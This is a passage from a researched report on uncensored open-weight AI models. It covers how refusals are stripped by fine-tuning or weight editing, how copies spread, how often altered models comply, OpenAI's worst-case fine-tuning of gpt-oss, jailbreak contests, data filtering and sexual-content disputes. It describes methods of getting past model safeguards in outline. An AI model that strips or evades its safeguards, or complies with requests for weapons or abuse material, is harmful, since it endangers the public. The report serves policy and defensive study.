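People remove refusals in two main ways, by training a model further or by editing its weights directly, and neither has to cost much. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Editing weights used to require a working knowledge of a model's internals, but in late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that does it with a single command.

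*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, is the most detailed account of what followed. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything that 15 prolific accounts published between January 2024 and early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

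Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often the sorting was wrong. The figures are counts of repositories, the folders in which a host stores a model, so the same weights can be counted many times.

Volunteers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the automated tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The tool accounted for slightly more than half of new originals in November 2025 and again in early 2026, or about 180 a month, which would explain roughly three-quarters of the increase. Its true share may be larger, because about a fifth of all originals carried no sign of how their makers had altered them. The number of accounts producing uncensored models grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. About half of the tool's users published more than one model, compared with less than a third of people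 who relied on fine-tuning.

Volunteers' choice of models to alter depends heavily on what companies release. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of the uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has stayed close to half since then, and most of these models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

Other researchers have reached quite different totals because they counted different things. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" but also for "roleplay", which would include some models whose makers had not altered the refusals. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with models and datasets known to lack safeguards, then followed records of which model descended from which. Their total includes models that never had safeguards to remove, such as an early base model from the French company Mistral with more than 19 million downloads.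 The American broadcaster NPR, in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), counted only models whose makers had edited the weights.

| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies | January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories matching search terms | To September 2025 | 8,608 |
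| Lin and colleagues | Models without safeguards, removed or never present | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |
| NPR | Models with edited weights | 2024 | About 600 |
| NPR | Models with edited weights | May 2026 | Over 6,000 |

### Why deleting a model does little

After a volunteer uploads an uncensored model, others compress it by quantization so that it fits on a home computer. They publish the compressed copies under their own accounts, sometimes on another host. These copies work without the original, so they remain available if Hugging Face deletes it.

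10a Labs found an average of about 2.4 copies for every original, but one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies. The people who make uncensored models and the people who copy them are mostly different. Only 24% of producers also repackaged models, so closing a producer's account doesn't stop most of the copying.

A host could act against the copiers instead, since three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of the three, which had made 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says the models still exist as copies elsewhere but gives no count. Lin and colleagues had already found a third of the uncensored models they studied on five other platforms. New copiers could also replace the old ones, because compressing a model is routine work with free software.

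Even if a host deleted every uncensored copy, anyone with the automated tool could make a new one from the official release, which the host would still carry. The tool's developer told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available in case hosts start taking such models down.

Takedowns can still deter casual users, perhaps because they make models less convenient to get. When 10a Labs searched GitHub for programs that use uncensored models, it found that the instructions for 43% of them mentioned one library from which a user can install a model with a single command, while 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Volunteers were publishing about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, a rise that began months before the automated tool existed. Convenience seems to have mattered more to these programmers than the number of models on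 offer.

### How often altered models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five that still had their developers' refusals, giving each 50 requests and using GPT-5 to judge the answers. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. GPT-5's judgments matched Sokhansanj's on 99.3% of 300 sampled answers. Model size made little difference. One model with about 14 billion parameters came sixth, ahead of several much larger ones.

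The gap is wide enough to show that the alterations work, but its exact size is less reliable. Most of the 20 altered models were not made from any of the five unaltered ones, so part of the gap may come from other differences between the models. One of the five unaltered models, which DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model, complied with 39% of requests.

The prompts also vary greatly in seriousness. They include requests for methamphetamine instructions and a phishing script aimed at elderly people, but also for a poem praising Tibetan independence, which people in most countries would not consider unsafe. Sokhansanj included the poem to cover Chinese as well as European rules.

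Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, tested 27 models on more serious requests in the July 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It asked each question once, without trying to persuade the models to comply, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. Two of the models were uncensored versions made by third parties that anyone could download. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Across all 27 models, 57% of the answers were outright refusals.

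Two models are too few to show how uncensored models behave in general, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has listed. The pilot also showed that refusals fail easily even when nobody has removed them. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the person asking claimed to be doing research but changed nothing else. Someone willing to lie about their motives therefore gains less from uncensoring a model than one would infer from the 89% and 100% figures.

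A model with its refusals removed can also comply with a request but give a wrong answer. Tech Against Terrorism accepts that these models sometimes perform measurably worse than the originals. Sokhansanj found that nonsensical answers made up only 2.6% of the altered models' output, but an answer can make sense and still contain incorrect chemistry.

Defenders of uncensored models often argue that the same information is on the web. Tech Against Terrorism tested this by comparing answers from 27 models with what a competent person could find by searching. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available material. At least 13 of those 15 still had their refusals. The result is a good reason to doubt the defenders' claim, but it is much weaker evidence about the extra danger from removing refusals.

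### Uses and harms

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use uncensored models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for the models in the survey, but a rented machine may download the same model again each time it starts. A single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time. The survey's 8,608 repositories made up less than half a per cent of the more than 2 million on Hugging Face.

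Programs that run on uncensored models are somewhat better evidence of use. Of the 1,643 that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and another 16% processed documents. 10a Labs classed 411 programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. "Content that exploits the missing safeguards" is a broad category, and only nine programs were dedicated malware generators. Most of the 1,643 programs seem to have small audiences. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or an average of about seven each.

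Some of the disagreement over harm is about what to count as harmful. Lin and colleagues list erotic role-play as a cybercriminal activity, alongside hacking and malicious code, whereas Hartford had defended it as a legitimate use. Some of the role-play they found involved children, though. They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

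Accounts of particular crimes contain less evidence. NPR describes a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was recommended the automated tool. Both accounts are based on what people wrote online, and neither shows that a model gave useful help.

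*Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found criminals exploiting thousands of open models for scams, disinformation and child sexual abuse material. The entry attributes the abuse to both missing safety features and poor platform security, so it can't show how much depended on removing refusals.

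People who fight crime also use these models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they help in catching bad actors and in cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said police may use one to simulate a possible attack. But Hunter also worried that, unlike a list of search results, a model might act as a cheerful companion to an isolated person and praise the idea of building a bomb.

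The automated tool's developer compared AI to a search engine and said criminal use is a consequence of AI being a tool. He also told NPR that a few companies decide what their models may discuss, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structures forever". This political argument can succeed even if uncensored models do some harm, as long as leaving the decision to a few companies would do more. Repository counts don't measure either harm, so they can't be used to decide whether the argument is right.

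Sokhansanj suggests that developers could let communities or individuals adapt a model's values, so that fewer people would feel they needed a fully uncensored model. This would address much of Hartford's complaint about culture but less of the complaint about power, because someone would still decide how far the adaptation could go.

The audience for these models has spread well beyond the forums. In October 2026 PewDiePie, one of the world's best-known YouTubers, unveiled an "uncensored" model for home computers. He said that OpenAI had banned him twice for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Downing, 2026, *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*). The reason he gave for the bans was therefore how he had trained the model, not its missing refusals. Hartford's 2023 models were also trained partly on ChatGPT's answers.

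### Venice.ai

Venice.ai has turned uncensored models into a substantial business. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman founded the company in 2024 as a private, less restricted alternative to ChatGPT. In July 2026 it raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). Venice reported more than 3.5 million registered users and said it had become profitable earlier that year. Its service passes requests to more than 200 open and proprietary models. The company says it keeps no record of prompts, and it leaves out many of the content filters its competitors use.

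The link to hobbyist work is unusually direct here and doesn't have to be inferred from dates or resemblance. 10a Labs reports that Venice commissioned Hartford, a hobbyist, to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Venice put its own name on the result. The makers' description, reproduced in FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, calls it a "collaborative project" and says it became the default model for all Venice users. Venice also sells a model that someone had altered with the automated tool.

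Hobbyists in turn reused the model. Volunteers published 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, and 77 projects on GitHub use either the model or Venice's paid service. At least one of these projects imitates a chatbot that criminals had sold for writing malware and scams.

OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its announcement *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop* advertised a refusal rate of 2.2% for Venice's model, compared with 71% for Claude and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. These are marketing figures, and a refusal rate depends largely on the questions asked. Hosted uncensored models were still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one among OpenRouter's 529 models.

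Venice sells access to closed models in the same catalogue as Hartford's. 10a Labs found versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini there, and OpenClaw's documentation lists both "Venice Uncensored" and an "anonymized" route to Claude. That route can hide a customer's identity from Anthropic, but Venice does not have Claude's weights, so it cannot remove the model's refusals.

Venice concedes that its lighter restrictions raise questions about misuse. It says it has built in some safeguards against illegal activity, but these may not stop much. Taylor reports in *Unleashed AI* that the security firm Certo used the service to generate phishing emails and malicious code, and that Venice was gaining a following on hacking forums. Certo sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming readers, but anyone with a subscription could repeat the test.

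Venice is far from being a frontier lab. It has about 45 employees, and most of the models it offers come from other developers. It adopted the hobbyists' practice with few changes, and did so in a web service, where Hartford had once thought refusals most justified. His 2023 post approved of popular web services that resist answering dangerous questions. Later that year, though, he told 404 Media that the choice belonged to whoever runs the service, and Venice made his model the default.

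## How labs responded to uncensored models, 2023 to 2026

Some companies responded to uncensored models by testing, before release, what an altered version of their own model could do, and researchers looked for ways to make models harder to alter. Several labs also made their products refuse less often. OpenAI cited uncensored models as a reason for the tests, so hobbyists' influence is easiest to document there. It is hardest to document in the labs' refusal policies, because users and competitors also pressed labs to refuse less.

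### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open-weight models have commonly estimated the risk of a release by measuring how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. As OpenAI prepared to release its two gpt-oss models, the team tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning.

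They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first removed the refusals through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

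OpenAI then went further than many hobbyists would have and trained gpt-oss in biology and computer security. For biology, the team taught it to search the web while reasoning and gave it public and internal datasets. They also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, plant errors in laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For security, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

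OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was probably below that level too.

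On a biology test that asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused. The altered version beat the score that OpenAI used as a rough baseline for human experts, so the original's refusals were a poor guide to what the model could do once altered. On other tests the gains were smaller, and the altered model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to look up) and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model.

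Security training barely helped. The original gpt-oss had never refused the security tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

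The security result soon stopped reflecting what AI can do. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Attackers would gain much more from removing refusals from an open-weight model with those abilities.

### How the results bore on the release

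OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during this work, and OpenAI concluded from their scores that gpt-oss would add little. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, which it released on 5 August 2025.

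The comparison with other open models is the weaker part of this case. Two rival releases made gpt-oss look safer without changing gpt-oss itself. If every developer reasons this way, a series of small steps could make open-weight models dangerous without any one release looking like the cause. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

They also concede that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability, but maintain that it does not significantly advance the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the study's concession as a reason to worry about the narrowing gap between open and closed models.

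The team did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them. This bias doesn't favour OpenAI, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. A more serious limitation is that the attack on gpt-oss may have been too weak. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try to restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

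OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

### Where the test came from

Wallace and colleagues explain the threat partly by noting that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. They cite three examples based on DeepSeek's R1 or its smaller offshoots: one uploaded to Hugging Face, one from an app for running models privately, and R1 1776, from the search company Perplexity. By the standards used for long-context methods, this is good evidence of influence, since a frontier lab names the practice and explains its own work as a response to it.

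The citation shows only that public uncensored models gave OpenAI a reason to run the test. OpenAI didn't need hobbyists to learn how to remove refusals. Wallace and colleagues also cite academic papers, from 2023 onward, on undoing safety training, and OpenAI says it had used the same process to make "helpful-only" versions of its other recent models, including ChatGPT agent. Anthropic described helpful-only models in a research paper in April 2022, more than a year before Hartford's post, so labs had models without refusals first but kept them private.

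OpenAI made the same kind of alteration to gpt-oss that hobbyists make, but it did so under controlled conditions and did not release the altered model.

Other developers were slow to follow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, one per developer. Only OpenAI reported testing what would happen if someone tampered with its model. Others may have run such tests without reporting them.

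The survey used download figures from October 2025, and at least one more company has since reported a test. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. Before the release, it tested versions with their refusals suppressed and ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of testing, so the method's spread from one lab to another is much better documented than any spread from hobbyists. Like OpenAI, the company concluded that its model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

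By November 2026, the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI had made uncensored versions a factor in deciding whether to release a model. Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary. They recommend an unrestricted release only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone had uncensored the model or fine-tuned it for harm. For riskier models, they suggest a staged release and give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its service, and it released the weights last.

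### From shared jailbreaks to paid contests

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks don't require access to the weights, so people can use them on closed models. ChatGPT users began sharing them on Reddit and Discord soon after the service opened in late 2022. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks from forums, chat servers, websites and public datasets over about a year.

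Labs turned some of this material into tests. OpenAI checked gpt-oss by inserting known jailbreaks into unsafe requests, and found it about as resistant as its closed model o4-mini. Labs also began paying people to find new jailbreaks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new set of filters around Claude. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it announced a contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding unknown flaws in the smaller gpt-oss model.

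OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that would defeat its biology safeguards on a closed model, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. But for the gpt-oss contest, it promised to publish a report and a dataset based on the findings. The difference makes sense because secrecy gives the developer of a closed model time to fix a flaw, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. Publishing flaws in an open model still carries a risk, since attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

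Hobbyists supplied many of the early jailbreaks and some of the skill, but the labs' contests had a precedent in software companies, which were paying outsiders to report security flaws decades before ChatGPT. People who test models outside these programmes have less protection. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise legal protection to good-faith researchers, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

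### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge largely intact, which helps explain why fine-tuning can undo the refusals easily. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep a model from acquiring the knowledge. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The researchers searched the training data for a list of biological terms. One version of the filter discarded every document containing two or more of them, which removed 8% to 10% of the data. Another version, used on the last part of the training data, ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one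 on the unfiltered data.

To measure the effect safely, the researchers tested "proxy" knowledge, which is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

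The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly broke those added defences, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

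O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Combining access to such information with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. Their models were small, had no chatbot training and were less capable than other open models of their size. Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a modest obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and running it longer would cost little. Good training data may be harder to get. The research dataset and tests used in the study cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

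Filtering also seems to work on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A hobbyist could therefore still make an uncensored model by removing the refusals from a filtered one. The resulting model would answer every question but contain little information about the filtered subjects. That would probably satisfy Hartford's novelists, who need a model to write convincing villains more than they need it to be accurate about virology. Filtering may work less well for computer security, because attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

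OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering training data. For gpt-oss, it cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half and filtered out hazardous material, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had the same cuts. Casper and colleagues take the conflicting results as a sign that success may depend on the details of the filter, which developers seldom publish.

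EleutherAI, a group with hobbyist roots, helped develop a defence against the misuse of altered models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea for this study, and Thinking Machines Lab credits EleutherAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute for work on data filtering. The link to hobbyists is only partial, because EleutherAI was an established research organisation by 2025 and the study also depended on a government institute and donated computing.

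### Tamper resistance in 2026

Defences added after training remained weak. Casper and colleagues report that the developers of these defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Casper and colleagues surveyed ten widely downloaded model families and found that none came with a report of tamper-resistant training, while six had at least a brief description of filtering or curating data for safety. Part of their stated reason for research on tamper resistance is hobbyists' practice, since they mention the thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also doubt that companies have much incentive to pay for this research. Any protection would be partial,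 and it is not yet clear whether a model can resist enough tampering for the protection to be meaningful. Even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Little had changed by November. Tse and colleagues write that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of alterations, and that attackers don't need to collect harmful training examples because they can make the model write them. They cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

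### OpenAI's revised rules on refusals

Labs had reasons to reduce refusals that were unrelated to uncensored models. When Anthropic introduced Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier versions had often refused harmless requests. Elon Musk's xAI had already advertised its Grok chatbot in November 2023 as answering questions that most other systems rejected.

OpenAI set out its position in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The revision of 12 February 2025 committed the company to "intellectual freedom". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. A model should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, but it should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without promoting an agenda. OpenAI also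 meant one section to cover every reason for refusing a request, so a model following the document should decline only for a reason given there.

The revision resembles some of Hartford's views, including his distinction between asking about a bomb and building one. The Model Spec also lets businesses and users customise a model's behaviour within limits that OpenAI sets. But companies that build products on OpenAI's models would want such control even if they had never heard of Hartford.

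OpenAI says it drew on alignment research, experience with real users and feedback about the first version. It had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and some of their comments led directly to changes. This is fairly good evidence that users had an influence. Those users could have included hobbyists, since people on the same forums may have both complained about refusals and removed them from models, but OpenAI does not mention uncensored models as a reason.

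Politics is another possible cause. ICAI's *OpenAI Updates Model Specifications Amid Shifts in Tech Policies* links the revision to a wider response by technology companies to the new Trump administration, which had taken office about three weeks earlier. Allies of the president had accused AI companies of censoring conservative views. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company had not made the changes to appease the administration and had long believed in giving users more control. A company would probably say this either way, but OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, before the election, already told models to assume that users had good intentions. Political pressure may have affected the timing and the language of "intellectual freedom" more than the underlying policy.

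OpenAI also changed its training method with GPT-5 in August 2025, introducing "safe completions", described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier training had mostly taught models to either comply with a request or refuse it. The new method assesses the safety of the answer and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within that limit. A model might therefore explain a process in general terms but leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

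OpenAI said it made the change because choosing only between complying and refusing works badly for subjects such as biology and computer security, where people can ask the same question for good or bad purposes. The change addresses part of the hobbyists' complaint, but the only evidence that they influenced it is that they complained first, and OpenAI presents it as a solution to a problem in its own safety training.

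### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity came much closer to doing what hobbyists do. DeepSeek's R1 evaded questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, which made it a poor choice for a search service. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 such subjects, gathered some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further to give factual answers. It published the weights in February 2025 as R1 1776, named after the year of American independence, and reported that the extra training had not weakened the model's reasoning.

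Like Hartford in 2023, Perplexity took an open-weight model, trained away refusals it disliked and released the result publicly, under the name R1 1776. Both also objected to the outlook behind those refusals, American in Hartford's case and Chinese in Perplexity's. But Perplexity targeted political evasions rather than trying to make a model that would answer anything, and it had an obvious commercial motive. The resemblance and the dates are therefore weak evidence that it borrowed from hobbyists. R1 1776 also provides little evidence about frontier labs' policies, because Perplexity is a search company that was adapting someone else's model.

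### Refusals in 2026

If uncensored models had put strong pressure on every lab, refusal rates should have converged at a low level. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for leading models in July 2026 on FORTRESS, a test that pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects, such as weapons and terrorism. A high score on the harmful requests means the model handled them safely, and a high score on the harmless ones means it rarely refused them.

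| Model | Weights | Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% |

Anthropic's model refused many more harmless requests than OpenAI's or Google's did, though these are one company's results on one test, on subjects where a lab might choose to be unusually strict. All three companies faced the same supply of uncensored models, so the gap probably has more to do with how each weighs wrongly refusing a request against wrongly answering one.

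## Sexual role-play and image editing, 2021 to 2026

Companies have disagreed about sexual content as much as about questions on weapons. In 2021 OpenAI's rules led the makers of AI Dungeon to filter players' stories, and some players left for services with fewer limits. By 2025 xAI was selling sexual features, and OpenAI had announced that it would allow erotica. OpenAI shelved that plan in 2026 before launching anything.

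Much of the early demand was for fiction about invented characters. A private sexual story about imaginary adults has no obvious victim, though critics worry that users will grow attached to chatbots and that children will get access. A sexual picture of a real person made without consent harms that person, who may never have used an AI product. Sexual images of children are a crime in many countries even when AI-generated. The same software can often produce all of this, so a company that wants to allow adult fiction has to find a way to block the rest.

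### AI Dungeon's filter

Players of AI Dungeon, some of whom helped discover step-by-step prompting, used it for sexual stories from the start. The game launched in December 2019 on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published. It won 100,000 players that month, and some soon came to love how fluently it wrote sexual content, according to a Wired report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Others complained that it introduced sexual themes unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon. Within days, Nick Walton, a co-founder of the game's maker, Latitude, said the company was working on a filter.

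Latitude later moved to GPT-3, a closed model, and so came under OpenAI's rules. In early 2021 it learned that players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* says that Latitude raised the matter with OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models, and that OpenAI changed its content policy. Utah Business reports instead that OpenAI raised the concern and Latitude acted on it. In either case, OpenAI had more leverage because it could cut off the model that Latitude's business depended on. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired.

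On 26 April 2021 Latitude began testing a filter for sexual content involving minors. In a statement quoted by Vice, it admitted that it had not told players beforehand. The filter made crude mistakes. TechSpot reported that it blocked a player who had typed "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". Many players were also angry to learn that moderators could read their private stories.

On 27 May Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon players' stories on 4chan. The company traces them to a contractor hired to label text so that OpenAI could detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says some of its data had gone into this work without its knowledge or permission.

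By August, OpenAI and Latitude had reached a compromise, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes. If a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send the request to one of its own models and the game would continue. OpenAI could therefore keep its model away from the content without deciding what players could write. Latitude has since stopped moderating unpublished single-player stories. Under AI Dungeon's later rules, the software generates several replies and delivers one that passes a filter against promoting or glorifying the sexual exploitation of children. Players face no penalty if a reply fails the filter, and no human reviews the story.

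### Where the players went

Some players had started building a replacement within weeks. NovelAI, a subscription service founded by members of the AI Dungeon community, opened to the public in June 2021. It ran on fine-tunes of open-weight models from EleutherAI and encrypted users' stories, which answered both complaints about Latitude. Others used KoboldAI, a free program for running such models at home. Nobody published a count of the people who left, but the new services show that there were enough of them to support a business.

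Much the same thing happened with companion chatbots, which play a continuing character such as a friend or partner. Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google engineers, launched in September 2022 and blocked sexual content. By early 2023 frustrated users had produced Pygmalion, an open-weight model fine-tuned for role-play. The companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, then restored it for existing customers in March after many of them protested. A few months later, this demand for sexual fiction led to SuperHOT, the fine-tune that helped start the work on longer contexts.

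Filtering closed models therefore drove some of their most committed users to open-weight models, where providers could not filter the output. Losing these users gave companies a commercial reason to reconsider the filters, but does not show that the filters were wrong. OpenAI and Latitude had acted in response to sexual content involving children, which few defenders of adult fiction would want to allow.

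### Stable Diffusion and its fine-tunes

Sexual images spread through the same communities after August 2022, when Stability AI and its research partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The release included a filter for sexual images, but it ran on the user's computer, so Stability AI could not enforce it. In November the company released a new version after filtering sexual images out of the training data, though people could keep using the first version. Users complained that the new version drew people badly, and Stability AI relaxed the data filter two weeks later.

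Volunteers soon published thousands of fine-tunes, many of them for sexual pictures of invented or cartoon characters. NovelAI launched its own image model in October 2022, and someone leaked the weights within days, which gave hobbyists another base to build on. Other fine-tunes reproduced a particular person's face and body. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported almost 35,000 such models available for download. About 96% depicted women, and people had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Downloads do not measure how many images people made, and some of the images would not have been sexual, but few of the women could have agreed to any of it.

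In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law.

Payment companies secured restrictions that the developer of a downloadable model could not enforce. In May 2025, under pressure from its card processor, Civitai banned models and images depicting real people. It continued to host sexual images of invented adults. Later laws made roughly the same distinction, based on consent.

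### xAI's companions and "spicy" setting

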